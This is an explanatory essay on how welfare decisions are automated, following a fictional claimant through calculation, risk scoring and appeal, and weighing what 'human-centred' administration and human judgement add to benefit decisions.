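# Human and machine roles in automated welfare decisions

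## How a welfare decision is automated and where people take part

An automated welfare decision is one that software makes, wholly or in part, about a person's benefits or how a welfare agency treats that person. Governments have made such decisions for decades. *Striking the Balance* (Enqvist, 2023), a study of Swedish social security, dates the full automation of the country's child allowance to 1979. In the Netherlands, a computer decided 77 per cent of child benefit applications in 2014, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, uses software to take employees' wages from tax records and calculate a new payment each month. It had 5.9 million recipients by December 2020, according to *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* (Griffiths, 2021).

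All of these schemes need people. Legislators set the conditions, programmers turn them into code, caseworkers (officials who handle individual claims or families) take the cases the software cannot settle, and judges hear appeals. Much of the debate about automation is over which of these tasks need a person and how much power that person should have to change the result. This includes the argument for "human-centred" administration, a phrase with several meanings.

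### Rules, scores and language models

A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written in advance, such as an income limit. It returns the same answer whenever it receives the same data, and its behaviour changes only when somebody edits the rules. Enqvist points out that a wrong entry can therefore lead directly to a wrong decision. Rule-based systems dominated Swedish public administration when Enqvist wrote, and Enqvist knew of no agency there that used machine learning to make formal, fully automated decisions against citizens.

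A risk score estimates how likely an outcome is, such as an overpayment or a long spell of unemployment. Developers usually start from past cases whose outcomes they know, and fit a statistical model that gives each recorded characteristic a weight. Australia's employment services used logistic regression, which adds up the weighted characteristics into a sum $z$ and converts it into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The Flemish employment service calculates its scores with machine learning on much larger data sets. Both kinds of score describe how people with similar records fared. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on Australian social services, says such predictions are far more accurate than random allocation, but misclassify some people and do not explain causes. It cites a study in which the Flemish tool was 2.6 times more likely to place jobseekers born abroad in the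 high-risk group by mistake. How much such a mistake matters depends on whether a high score leads to an offer of training or to compulsory programmes and the threat of sanctions.

A language model produces text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. It can read a claimant's letter or summarise a regulation, which a conventional rule-based system cannot do. However, it does not work from a fixed list of conditions, and the same question can produce different answers. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, released by Georgetown University's Beeck Center in March 2025, describes four experiments towards a more indirect use, in which the language model drafts the rules, a rule-based system applies them, and a person can inspect the code before it is used on any claim. Researchers asked commercial models to turn the eligibility rules for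 American food aid and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) into plain summaries, pseudocode or working code. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the results date quickly.

### One claim from statute to appeal

Mara, a fictional claimant, works part-time in a shop, has one child and looks after her disabled father. She applies for a fictional income-tested benefit, one that shrinks as earnings rise.

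The law begins to shape her claim long before she applies. Suppose parliament sets a full award of 800 a month and reduces it by half of any earnings above 300. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) observe in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that laws with this if–then structure translate easily into algorithms, whereas a law that only lists the interests an official must weigh does not. The drafters therefore decide much of how work will be divided between software and officials, within whatever limits the law puts on automation. Software can help them by estimating what a draft would cost, but people who answer to voters still choose whom to support and how generously. Sweden's sickness benefit shows the limits of if–then law. The agency only partly automated the handling of claims, because it considered that a claimant's capacity for work needs individual assessment.

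Programmers and agency lawyers then write the code. A statute can leave open whether "earnings in a month" means pay for work that Mara did in that month or pay that reached her bank account in it, but a program has to use one or the other. In Mara's scheme, the programmers and lawyers choose the date on which the wage arrives. Software can test the finished code on thousands of sample cases, but people have to say what the right answer in each case would be, and they can get it wrong. Designers of the Dutch student grants system coded the rules on travel expenses according to a reading that an administrative court later rejected.

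The next step is to gather the data. Software can fetch Mara's wage from the tax authority and her address from a population register and compare the two records, so she does not have to send payslips. It needs what Enqvist calls "structural accuracy", which means that the facts must be true and in a form that a machine can use. Mara could truthfully describe the care she gives her father in many ways. A caseworker can read any of these descriptions and ask about anything unclear, but an online form accepts only the answers that its designers foresaw.

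An agency may have a fact on file and still not use it. *You reap what you code* (Mears, 2024) gives an example from Universal Credit that would affect someone like Mara. When a claimant started to receive carer's allowance (a separate benefit) after the Universal Credit award had begun, the system automatically subtracted the allowance as income but did not automatically add the extra amount that Universal Credit provides for carers. Mears, an adviser at the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, draws on interviews with 28 claimants and 13 advisers, case reports and about 50 freedom of information requests. These sources are good evidence of how such an error arises, but only weak evidence of its frequency.

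Software is best at the calculation itself. With earnings $E$ above 300, Mara's award is $800 - 0.5 \times (E - 300)$, and never less than zero. She earns 900 a month and receives 500. If her payday falls on a bank holiday and her employer pays early, two wages may land in one month and none in the next. The formula then gives 50 for the first month and 800 for the second, a total of 850 instead of 1,000, though her job and her pay have not changed. She receives less because the 300 allowance goes unused in the month without earnings.

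Griffiths found this pattern among Universal Credit claimants in a study of 53 households. Payments dropped, sometimes to zero, when two sets of wages fell into one assessment period, and many people lost an earnings allowance. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that counting both wages was irrational, and therefore unlawful, where a monthly payday had merely shifted. CPAG describes the amended regulations that followed. A caseworker could easily see that Mara's earnings had not doubled, but would need the power to depart from the calculation to act on it.

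Officials never see most claims, so the agency must select which ones they should check. Software can rank every claim within seconds, by fixed rules or by a risk score. Zouridis and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authority used a computer to decide roughly 90 per cent of some 11 million annual returns and fraud-risk rules to select the rest for officials. Finding out why a case looks odd takes a different skill. Mara's double wage might well trigger a flag, and an official could clear it up in minutes by telephoning her employer. But officials in such a system see only the cases that the software selects. If it doesn't flag her claim, no official will notice the double wage or the missing carer's supplement.

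Software can also act on the result immediately. In Universal Credit, the system automatically ended a claim when recorded earnings exceeded the limit, and the couples in Griffiths's study then had to apply again the following month. The system also took deductions for old debts automatically, without telling claimants the amounts in advance. A person at this step can delay ending a claim or taking a deduction until the claimant has had a chance to respond.

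Mara can appeal. Software can register the request, assemble the file and track deadlines. A reviewing official, and then a judge, can consider facts the form had no room for and check whether the code matches the statute. This only helps if the appeal reaches them. Universal Credit claimants must usually ask the department to reconsider before they can go to a tribunal, but Mears found no dedicated way to make this request in the online account. Claimants wrote a note in their online journal instead, and some officials just replied that the award was correct. The system also overwrote old payment statements with the amended ones, so claimants could not compare the two.

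### Where a person can stand

Within about forty years, the Dutch student grants agency, one of two cases that Bovens and Zouridis studied, gave people nearly every role they can have in an automated decision.

At first, officials decided students' applications without computers. They judged each applicant's talent and need, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes knew the students personally. They also gave a young woman less than a young man on the ground that she could sew her own clothes. Computers were introduced in the mid-1960s to store data and print letters, and they took over more of the assessment each year. By the early 1980s, officials still approved each output and were formally responsible for it, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided without them.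 Staff typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected, so the officials who still had real power over a case were those who heard objections and appeals.

The Dutch agency passed quickly through a stage between deciding alone and pressing the button, in which officials decided with advice from software. Employment advisers in Portugal and Flanders work this way. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) explains that software there estimates a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and recommends a service, which the adviser may accept or override. On paper this resembles approving each output, since both put a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before the output takes effect. That person may still be unable to do anything useful. The stricter term "meaningful human review" applies only where the reviewer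 has the authority, information, time and competence to change the result.

A person can also monitor many outputs at once by checking totals, error rates and unusual patterns, without opening each file. In Sweden's dental care subsidy, people can do little besides monitor, since software handles about 99 per cent of cases from investigation to decision. All of the Swedish agency's systems stop automatic processing when data are missing or a reliability score is low. Finally, some people design the rules and may never see a claim.

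These positions differ most in discretion, an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in a case. In the classic account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with citizens make, in important respects, the policy they are supposed to carry out. Welfare regulations are too long and change too often for anyone to follow in full, and caseloads leave too little time for each person. Officials therefore invent routines and shortcuts, which together become the policy the public actually receives.

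Lipsky thought that discretion would survive attempts to abolish it, partly because many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format and partly because people want officials to respond to special circumstances. He thought it also sustained workers' self-respect and clients' belief that workers could help them. He recognised that, at its worst, discretion led to favouritism and stereotyping. His theory is based on observation of American public services in the 1970s, and his book does not measure how often officials bend rules or who benefits.

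Bovens and Zouridis accept much of this picture and argue that automation moves discretion to whoever decides what a vague term means in the code. That person makes the kind of choice caseworkers used to make, but it applies to every claimant at once. They call the result a "system-level bureaucracy", in contrast to Lipsky's street-level one and to the "screen-level" stage in between, where officials work through fixed templates on a computer. They see real gains in it. For example, one head of the student grants department had concluded that a student needed no help after seeing from the window that the student came by car, and an automated system cannot base a decision on such a glimpse. But they fear rigidity. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, notes that a frontline official could soften a rule for one person, while softening a coded rule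 means redesigning the system. As a partial remedy, Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses, public access to the decision rules and a right to have a staff member assess one's situation.

The claim rests on two Dutch agencies, one for student grants and one for traffic fines, which both process huge numbers of similar cases under detailed law. It expressly excludes teaching, nursing and policing. The 2020 update, written with van Eck, keeps the main thesis but qualifies it. Officials can still influence a result through the data they enter, people still decide hard cases, and data analysts have gained discretion by choosing which patterns to look for. The update also cites research by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that front-line discretion had become hidden rather than moved. Automation therefore seems to remove a good deal of caseworkers' discretion in routine claims and to create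 new discretion among designers, though not necessarily in equal amounts.

### Two errors, and a cost that neither one counts

The people and software involved in a welfare decision can make two opposite kinds of error, regardless of which has discretion. A wrongful denial harms a claimant by refusing or stopping a benefit they are entitled to. A wrongful payment costs the public money by paying someone who is not entitled to the benefit, or by paying too much.

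When an agency chooses how high a risk score must be to trigger action, it trades wrongful payments against mistaken flags. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 claims are wrong, and the chosen cut-off flags 90 per cent of them along with 5 per cent of the correct claims. The agency then has 180 well-founded flags and 490 mistaken ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged claims are correct. If a flag stops the payment, the agency has made 490 wrongful denials. If a flag only sends the file to a competent official, most of those 490 claimants may never notice. A higher cut-off would produce fewer mistaken flags but let more wrongful payments through. Better data can reduce both errors.

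Dedyaev compares six state and county systems in the United States and treats who bears the consequences of a mistaken flag as the decisive feature of a design. He also argues that agencies drift towards control because they can count money saved and violations found within a budget year, but cannot count the crises they prevented. Six cases cannot establish how common that drift is, but prevented crises are indeed harder to see. People who never complete a claim are the hardest to see, since they appear in no tally of wrong decisions. Take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit, does account for them, so a system could decide every application correctly and still have low take-up.

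One reason people do not apply for a benefit, or give up on it, is administrative burden, which is the time, effort and distress involved in getting or keeping it. Automation can reduce or increase this burden. Dutch parents in a standard case need only check an application that the computer has prepared from the birth register, and the payment rises automatically when they have another child. Parents on Universal Credit who claimed childcare costs had to upload invoices and receipts every month, and Griffiths found that this work, along with checking fluctuating payments and disputing mistakes, fell mostly on women. Some working mothers in the study cut their hours or left their jobs under the strain. The study did not set out to examine automation, and its interviews with 90 claimants cannot establish how common these experiences are nationally, but they show a burden that counting correct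 payments would not measure.

### Why child protection belongs here

In child protection, social services receive reports that a child may be at risk and must decide which families to visit, often without the family having asked for help. This matters to the study of welfare decisions because some of the strongest field trials of officials working with risk scores come from child protection, and because the same local governments often run both child protection and welfare. One of Dedyaev's six cases is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives call screeners in a Pennsylvania county a score for each referral. The two errors are more serious here than in welfare, because officials may miss a danger to a child or investigate a family needlessly. Child protection is not a benefit, so there is no entitlement to calculate. Its results are therefore most relevant to the point in Mara's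 claim where the agency picks cases for review, and have very little bearing on how her award is calculated.

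## What human-centred administration means

One common idea of human-centred administration is that people should keep control of decisions and use machines to make them better. In *Effects of digitalization on the human centricity of social security administration*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization, Lee-Archer (2023) argues that machines should "augment rather than replace" human decision-making wherever fairness and sound spending depend on discretion, compassion, reasoning, judgement and empathy. The paper covers how this applies from policymaking through to dealings with the public, and includes 13 short case studies. Lee-Archer also argues that nothing can substitute for policy based on good evidence.

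This would presumably allow software to halve Mara's earnings above 300, which takes no compassion, but perhaps not to judge how much care she gives her father. But Lee-Archer also writes, without any such condition, that human-centred administrations keep "the human dimension" in control of decision-making. Read strictly, that would require an official in every case, while a looser reading might require only that a minister approved the code.

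The software company SAP used similar wording a few years earlier. *Rise of the Machines*, its report on social security technology between 2017 and 2019, calls the principle "human in control" and gives three examples. An Australian agency predicted which of its customers might fall into debt, a Korean agency looked for suspicious entries in asset declarations, and a British agency searched for households that might qualify for more benefits. In each case, a person was meant to judge the machine's suggestion and decide what to do. SAP sells to social security agencies, so its report is weak evidence of how well this worked. Its reasons for keeping people in control were that machine learning was still new, the data were patchy and the ethical questions were unresolved. Reasons like these can stop applying as the technology matures. Lee-Archer's reason applies for as long as compassion and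 empathy need a person, and whether they do is a moral question as well as a technical one.

The related phrase "human in command" appears in the ILO's *Work for a brighter future* (2019), the report of a commission led by Cyril Ramaphosa and Stefan Löfven. The commission wanted humans, not algorithms, to take the final decisions affecting work. It was thinking of employers who manage and monitor staff through software, sensors and wearable devices. It did not apply the phrase to benefit claims, so quoting it in a debate about welfare extends its original use.

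Frota (2026), an ILO official writing in a personal capacity, has since drawn a different line for welfare in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Frota accepts that software may apply a fixed legal formula. Portugal's social security website, for example, lets people calculate their benefits in advance with the formula that the administration uses. Predictions, however, are wrong some of the time by design, and their errors lead to late, reduced or refused payments. Frota therefore thinks that a prediction may inform a decision about entitlement but must never be the decision. Under this rule, software could calculate Mara's award by itself, but could not end it on the basis of a risk score alone.

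### Four senses of the term

All these writers are concerned with human decisions, meaning that a person decides the case or at least has the last word. People also use "human-centred" and nearly identical phrases for things that have little to do with who decides.

One of them is user-centred design. Estonia's Social Insurance Board took this approach when it rebuilt its family benefits, as it explains in the OECD's *Pro-active Family Benefits* (2019). Its team interviewed parents, other citizens and social workers, and tried to focus on what a person needs. It came to regard government officials as a "middle man" that it could cut out. This would seem odd to anyone who takes human-centred administration to mean that humans make the decisions.

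An administration can also be human-centred because of its outcomes, whoever or whatever produces them. The ILO commission's "human-centred agenda" is largely about outcomes, including lifelong learning, an adequate living wage and social protection from birth to old age. A government could pursue that social protection with many caseworkers or hardly any.

Finally, the people affected may have a say in the system. The commission wanted workers and managers to negotiate the design of work. In welfare, the equivalent would be for claimants' organisations to have some influence over which data an agency uses or what it counts as income. The Estonian interviews fall short of this because a design team that listens carefully to parents is still free to ignore them.

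The commission's report uses three of the four senses of "human-centred" in its executive summary alone: humans making decisions, outcomes for people, and people having a say. An agency that promises to follow the report could be promising any of the three.

### A family benefit that nobody applies for

Austria has paid its family allowance without an application since May 2015. The hospital or a parent tells the civil registry office about a birth, and the office notifies the social insurance agency. That agency sends the child's social security number to the tax authority, which pays the parents, according to SCOOP4C, a European project on reusing data that governments already hold. Software checks the conditions against insurance and residence records. If information is missing, such as a bank account, the software automatically sends the parents a request for it.

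No official decides on an Austrian family allowance when the records are complete. The Rechnungshof's *Familienbeihilfe* (2018), a report by Austria's national auditors, found that about 60 per cent of registered births in 2016 were processed without any contact with the authorities. The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Automatic Family Allowances without Application* puts the saving for citizens at 39,000 hours a year, or about half an hour for each of the roughly 80,000 families concerned.

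Estonia's scheme, which started in October 2019, requires a little more from parents. Every night, software looks for new births in the population register, collects the parents' income and employment records, and emails them an offer. A parent then logs in and confirms it, and can change the bank account or leave the benefit to the other parent. The human in the loop is therefore the claimant. The board's reason is that the state can make the first move but cannot know what is best for a family. ERR News' *Parents no longer have to apply for family benefits* explains that parents must still accept the offer. Someone who never opens the email could therefore miss out.

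According to the OECD page, each application used to take officials and parents about two hours of work, and a parent now needs about 30 seconds. Only the older figure includes officials' time, so the two are not quite comparable, but parents clearly have much less to do.

None of these numbers shows that more families receive the money. In Estonia, 97 per cent of parents already applied under the old system, so take-up could rise by only about 3 percentage points. Automatic payment could raise take-up much more for benefits that many entitled people never claim, but many of those benefits depend on income, rent or care, which are harder to establish from a register than a birth is.

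Germany is introducing a similar scheme. In July 2026, its parliament, the Bundestag, passed the *Gesetz zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026), a law on child benefit without an application. The government plans to start in March 2027 for second and later children and in November 2027 for first children, according to a Bundestag explainer. The finance ministry expects about 300,000 fewer first applications a year, according to *Antragsloses Kindergeld* (2026), a statement by Michael Schrodi, one of its state secretaries. Under the bill that went to the Bundestag, the family benefits office should pay automatically when it knows all the relevant facts and a bank account, and has no doubt that the family is entitled. These conditions are sensible, but they favour families on whom the state already has good records.

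Most parents in Norway receive child benefit automatically, but people on low incomes disproportionately have to apply by hand. Larsson (2020), in *Digitization or equality*, found this using process mining, a method of sorting and interpreting data. The finding is evidence that the burden of applying is unequal, but not necessarily that take-up is, since people who apply can still receive the benefit. Poorer families also have more to lose if they give up. In Austria, the Rechnungshof reports, family payments made up 16 per cent of household income in the poorest quarter of households and 3 per cent in the richest.

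Larsson and Haldar (2021), in *Can Computers Automate Welfare?*, think this problem goes deeper than bad data. They argue that an automatic benefit cannot at once be precise, reach everyone and serve a policy designed without regard to the computer's requirements. Suppose the law awards a benefit to whichever parent mostly looks after the child, but the register contains only the child's official address. If the software pays the parent at that address, it will sometimes pay the wrong one. If it skips separated parents and lets them apply, it no longer reaches everyone. Parliament could instead change the law so that the benefit follows the official address. The software would then be precise and reach everyone, but parliament would have fitted the policy to the database.

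The argument is strongest against schemes that offer no other way to claim. A mixed system can automate the easy cases and give the others to officials, but this creates the unequal burden that Larsson found. Estonia has a mixed system. Parents there who get no offer can apply online, by post or at an office, according to Global Estonian's *How can I apply for family benefits*.

The automatic family benefit does badly on human decision-making and well on user-centred design. Its outcomes are probably good for most families and less good for those with incomplete records. Parents have no say over its rules, though a government could give them one.

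The same links between registers can also be used to stop a benefit. At the time of the Rechnungshof's audit, the Austrian ministries were planning new software that would stop the allowance as soon as a change in the residence register ended a family's entitlement, although it could send some cases to an official instead. The auditors wanted the registers connected quickly to prevent wrongful payments. Neither the automatic award nor the automatic stop involves a human decision, but a mistaken stop takes away money that a family is already living on.

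### A wrongful denial that an official signs

Suppose that Mara's scheme excludes car owners. She sold her car for scrap three years ago, but a register still lists it, so the software proposes to refuse her claim. An official with forty such proposals to clear by the end of the day signs the refusal. A human has made the final decision, which is what the ILO commission asked for in the workplace. The website may even give Mara the bad news in plain language within seconds, but she still doesn't get the benefit she is entitled to.

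Frota, drawing on research by Amnesty International, reports a similar case in Serbia, where a register called the Social Card, launched in 2022, excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people from support. Roma and people with disabilities were over-represented among them. Frota does not say how many of those excluded were entitled to support, so the estimate is not a count of wrongful denials. The data were often out of date or misleading. They included cars that people had long since sold for scrap, and one entry treated a donation for a funeral as income. The system was only semi-automated, but it restricted social workers' freedom to visit people and check, which shows that an agency can keep its social workers and still make it harder for them to notice mistakes.

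Frota warns that human oversight easily becomes a rubber stamp, for instance when an institution gives its caseworkers no incentive to challenge a recommendation. If managers question officials every time they override a recommendation but never when they approve one, officials will soon learn to approve them. Any test of meaningful human review should therefore include incentives.

Mara's official arguably did not really decide, so "human decisions" could be defined as those with meaningful human review. This is a better standard, but it does not distinguish Mara's wrongful denial from the Austrian allowance, because no official made a meaningful decision in either case. Distinguishing them requires looking at outcomes, since the allowance pays a family what it is owed while the denial leaves Mara without support.

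### Whether the term can forbid anything

A sceptic could conclude that "human-centred" is too vague to rule anything out. An agency that pays benefits automatically can justify the label by its outcomes, and one whose officials sign whatever the software proposes can cite its human decisions. An agency with neither can cite its interviews with users. If almost any system qualifies in some sense, claimants cannot tell from the label how the agency will treat them.

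This criticism is fair when the phrase stands alone in a strategy or press release. It is much less convincing once an agency specifies which sense it means, because each sense can become a requirement that an outsider can check. The numbers below are only illustrations.

A requirement for human decisions could be that no benefit is refused, reduced or stopped until an official with the power to reject that decision has examined the file. Auditors could test this by mixing 100 fictional files with known mistakes into the officials' work. If the officials catch the mistakes in only 12 of them, their review offers very little protection against wrong decisions.

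For user-centred design, an agency could be required to show before launch that nine out of ten claimants in a trial can report a change and challenge a decision without help. Who takes part matters, because a trial with parents on steady monthly salaries would not have revealed what happens to Mara when two paydays fall in one month.

Outcomes need to be measured for everyone entitled to a benefit. Each year, the agency could publish the share of entitled people in each income group who received the right amount on time, and it could be required to correct any gap between groups of more than five percentage points. It would have to estimate these shares from a sample of the whole population, because its own files leave out many of the people who never applied.

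Giving claimants a say is the hardest part to define. A law could require the agency to give claimants' organisations the draft rules and test results three months before launch, and to answer their objections in writing before launching. An outsider can easily check the dates and the written answers, but not whether anybody took the objections seriously. A right to delay the launch would give the organisations more power. Surveys of claimants' preferences are useful, but they leave all the power with the agency.

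The requirement for human decisions applies only to results that harm the claimant. It would allow Austria's automatic award and prohibit the automatic stop that the ministries were planning, and the official who signed Mara's refusal would probably have breached it. It would not help a parent whom the software overlooks, because there would be no proposed refusal for an official to examine. If that parent never applies, only the count of entitled people would reveal the loss.

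## Philosophical arguments for human and for machine judgement

If an official must examine every refusal and sanction, claimants wait longer for decisions and the public pays more salaries. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what the official's judgement adds, and so about whether it is worth the delay and expense.

Suppose part-time workers in Mara's scheme must meet an employment adviser every month, and anyone who misses a meeting loses 200 from their next payment. The rules list three excuses: the claimant's own illness, a job interview and a family funeral. An hour before one meeting, Mara's son has an asthma attack and she takes him to hospital. The software finds no listed excuse in her file and cuts her payment.

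Few people would defend this sanction. The agency could easily amend the rules and have programmers add "child in hospital" to the code as a fourth excuse, without involving a caseworker. If that is enough, Mara's case is an argument for better code rather than more officials. Whether it is enough depends on what was wrong with the sanction.

### Correcting a rule that misfires

One answer goes back to Aristotle's idea of equity, the correction of a law where its general wording gives the wrong result. Legislators have to write in general terms and cannot foresee every case, so sometimes a case falls under the words of a rule but outside its purpose. Somebody should then have the power to decide it as the legislators would have if they had thought of it. Mara's sanction is presumably meant to stop people skipping meetings without a good reason, and she had a very good reason.

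This is different from mercy, which softens a penalty that a person has lawfully incurred. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) stands by earlier work that gives both equity and mercy a strong role in legal adjudication, but notes that Kantians and utilitarians have long had doubts about mercy. Mara's case doesn't depend on that dispute, because she argues that the penalty should never have applied to her.

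However, the legislators may have closed the list on purpose. A closed list is cheap to administer and predictable, and it stops officials from inventing excuses for people they like. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) compares a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with an order to "drive reasonably". Only the order allows for facts that nobody listed in advance. If the law allows only three excuses, Mara's hospital letter is irrelevant, and a conscientious official would have to sanction her too.

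A defender of equity can reply that whoever wrote "the claimant's own illness" probably forgot about children. If parliament had debated the hospital excuse and rejected it, Mara's disagreement would be with parliament. But the objection shows that involving an official achieves nothing by itself. Equity needs a law that lets somebody depart from the list, such as a general "good reason" clause or the hardship clauses that Bovens and Zouridis proposed.

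Adding the fourth excuse corrects this error for every parent at once, which a kind official could not do. But it doesn't help a claimant whose father collapses, or who waits with a neighbour's child for an ambulance. Programmers could write a broader excuse, "any medical emergency", but then someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency. Equity therefore requires a way to make exceptions to the code in cases that nobody has listed yet.

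### Judging one case on its merits

Equity means repairing a rule that is taken to be basically sound. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, works from a more demanding idea, individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. An algorithm sorts people by features that its designers chose or that it extracted from past cases, and gives everyone with the same recorded features the same result. Binns concludes that only human judgement can serve individual justice in any meaningful way.

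The difference from equity is clearer if the agency replaces its three excuses with a risk score. Suppose 85 per cent of claimants who missed a meeting without phoning had no good reason. Mara did not phone because she was in an ambulance with her son. A score based on those files would misjudge her despite being accurate for the group, and there would be no badly worded rule to correct. Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace’s Demon and the Rule of Succession*, observes that even if everyone else with certain features has acted in one way, the next person may act differently. A participant in one of Binns's experiments made much the same point, saying "He isn't the same person" about a man whom a lender had refused after comparing him with past borrowers.

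The legal theorist Frederick Schauer objects in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that people generalise too. An official who believes Mara's hospital letter relies on the generalisation that such letters are rarely forged. One who accepts that she couldn't phone relies on a view of what parents in ambulances can usually manage. Without any generalisations, the official would have no basis for judging. Huq adds that a machine can be given evidence about the individual and that officials may go by statistics.

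Schauer's objection seems to defeat the strict version of individual justice, which forbids generalising at all. It doesn't defeat a weaker version, which requires that new facts can enter the decision. An official can ask Mara why she didn't phone, and her answer may raise something that no designer thought of. The official will still generalise, but from a fuller description of what happened. A fixed rule or an ordinary risk score can't do this. But a language model can ask follow-up questions, so the weaker version does not obviously support Binns's claim that only a human will do.

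Supporters of prediction also propose improving the system until it catches the exceptions. Binns doubts that more data will always help, because the necessary data may not exist. A lender may have no repayment records for people with low credit scores because it has never lent to them. Likewise, an agency that sanctions everyone who fails to phone never learns how many of them would have come to the next meeting anyway. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that anyone who could pick out the exceptions in advance would already know the correct decisions and would not need the data-driven rule. Adding a single case to the training data can also change the whole rule, so a correction made for Mara might create mistakes for other people.

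Written rules are easier to amend, because adding a fourth excuse doesn't change the other three. But the amendment only moves Mara into a smaller group, and would treat her the same as a parent who took a child to a routine check-up that could easily have been on another day. The programmers could separate those two cases, then separate emergencies by severity, and keep adding distinctions, but Mara couldn't plan her month around thousands of excuses. Endicott and Yeung (2021) see some benefits in using data to personalise the law, but argue that doing so without restraint is incompatible with the rule of law, because it disregards the agency of individuals and of the state.

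The amendment therefore fails the test of individual justice, but most human administration would fail it too. An agency that cannot afford to have officials study every file will probably have them study only the files of people who complain. Claimants confident enough to complain would then get an individual assessment, while the code would decide the other cases. Binns recognises that human judgement may be applied unevenly, and treats this as a problem of justice in its own right.

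### Someone to answer for the decision

Another argument concerns responsibility. A state that takes money from someone owes that person a justification. Besides stating what caused the decision, somebody must defend the reason for it, consider objections and change the decision if an objection is good. Nobody can hold a program responsible in this way, so a person must answer for what it does. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) makes a related point about legitimacy. The public needs grounds for trusting those who decide about benefits and burdens, and a practical way to act on its distrust.

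Huq replies that states often act without giving reasons. Courts refuse to hear appeals, and legislatures pass statutes, without explaining why. Automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the system's aims and data. Huq suggests that reasons fixed in code may be harder to manipulate afterwards than those that courts give.

This reply works well for routine cases but badly for Mara, because the designers' reasons for recognising three excuses, however good, do not address a situation they never considered. She needs somebody who can respond to it now, though not necessarily a caseworker. A head of service who must explain why the excuse is missing, and can refund the 200, would help her more than a junior official who can only read out what is on the screen. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight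 of Government Algorithms* and warns that such policies can allow agencies and software vendors to blame frontline staff for the harms of the algorithms they operate.

The fourth excuse gives the agency better reasons for its future decisions, but it doesn't establish who is accountable for Mara's sanction or who is responsible for finding a fifth excuse. A clear and accurate explanation written for her by a language model wouldn't establish this either, unless someone at the agency had to take responsibility for it.

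Schauer pointed out in a 1995 article that giving reasons also pushes officials towards rules. An official who tells Mara that the sanction is lifted because her child was in hospital has given a reason that also covers the next parent whose child is in hospital. If the official then sanctions that parent, the agency has to explain why it treated the two differently. Giving reasons case by case would therefore eventually produce the fourth excuse by itself.

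### Being heard

Even a correct and well-explained decision can seem disrespectful if the agency never listened to the person. People need to explain and justify what they do, and losing the opportunity "denies our self-worth", according to the administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw, whom Huq quotes. If respect requires a hearing, and only a person can really hear someone, the agency should let Mara speak to a person before it takes her money.

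Huq doubts that human decision-makers are reliably more respectful than machines. In a mass system, Mara may face a powerful stranger who airs her failings, dislikes her and decides her case in minutes. An impersonal process could harm her dignity less. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that was said to be easier to talk to because users did not feel judged. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human listener might be "little more than an aesthetic preference" and could fade with the next generation.

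There is some experimental evidence on both sides. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed people fictional automated decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Participants worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity, but considering that a machine had made the decision also eased some of their concerns. None of the decisions was about welfare and nobody stood to lose income, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of objection people have than of how strongly claimants hold them.

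Huq's objection is strongest against compulsory interviews and much weaker against a hearing that Mara may request or decline. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also reject the inference that machines must judge better because people judge so badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. For example, an official who has been frightened for a child may understand at once why Mara didn't think of phoning.

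With the fourth excuse in the code, Mara could tick a box and never have to plead with anyone. That is better than a hearing if respect means not having to justify herself to a stranger, but worse if it means having a chance to tell her side.

### Discretion as moral work and as a danger

Some of the best-known arguments about discretion are older than the current software. They concern officials and rules, but they apply directly to code.

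Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist who worked as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency, studied the moral side of the discretion that Lipsky described. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), he argues that frontline officials have to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful, and that these demands conflict. An adviser who spends half an hour on Mara's explanation is responsive to her but keeps six other people waiting. If no ranking of the demands is right for every case, someone has to weigh them on the spot, which is moral work even when it looks clerical.

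Zacka also raises the best objection. The pressure of the job tends to narrow officials' outlook, so that some become indifferent, some become suspicious enforcers and some devote themselves to a few clients at the expense of the rest. Mara might be assigned an enforcer. Zacka would still let officials keep their discretion and would support them in using it, partly through colleagues who see cases differently. That would be hard for an overstretched welfare office. The fourth excuse would remove only one of the adviser's daily dilemmas.

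Kenneth Culp Davis, an American administrative lawyer, worried more about the official who enforces the rules. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), he argued that much injustice comes from discretion that nobody confines or checks. An official who is free to excuse Mara is also free to refuse, perhaps because of a bad mood or a prejudice. On this view, nobody's income should depend on such things, so agencies should eliminate unnecessary discretion and control the rest through rules, published reasons, precedents and review.

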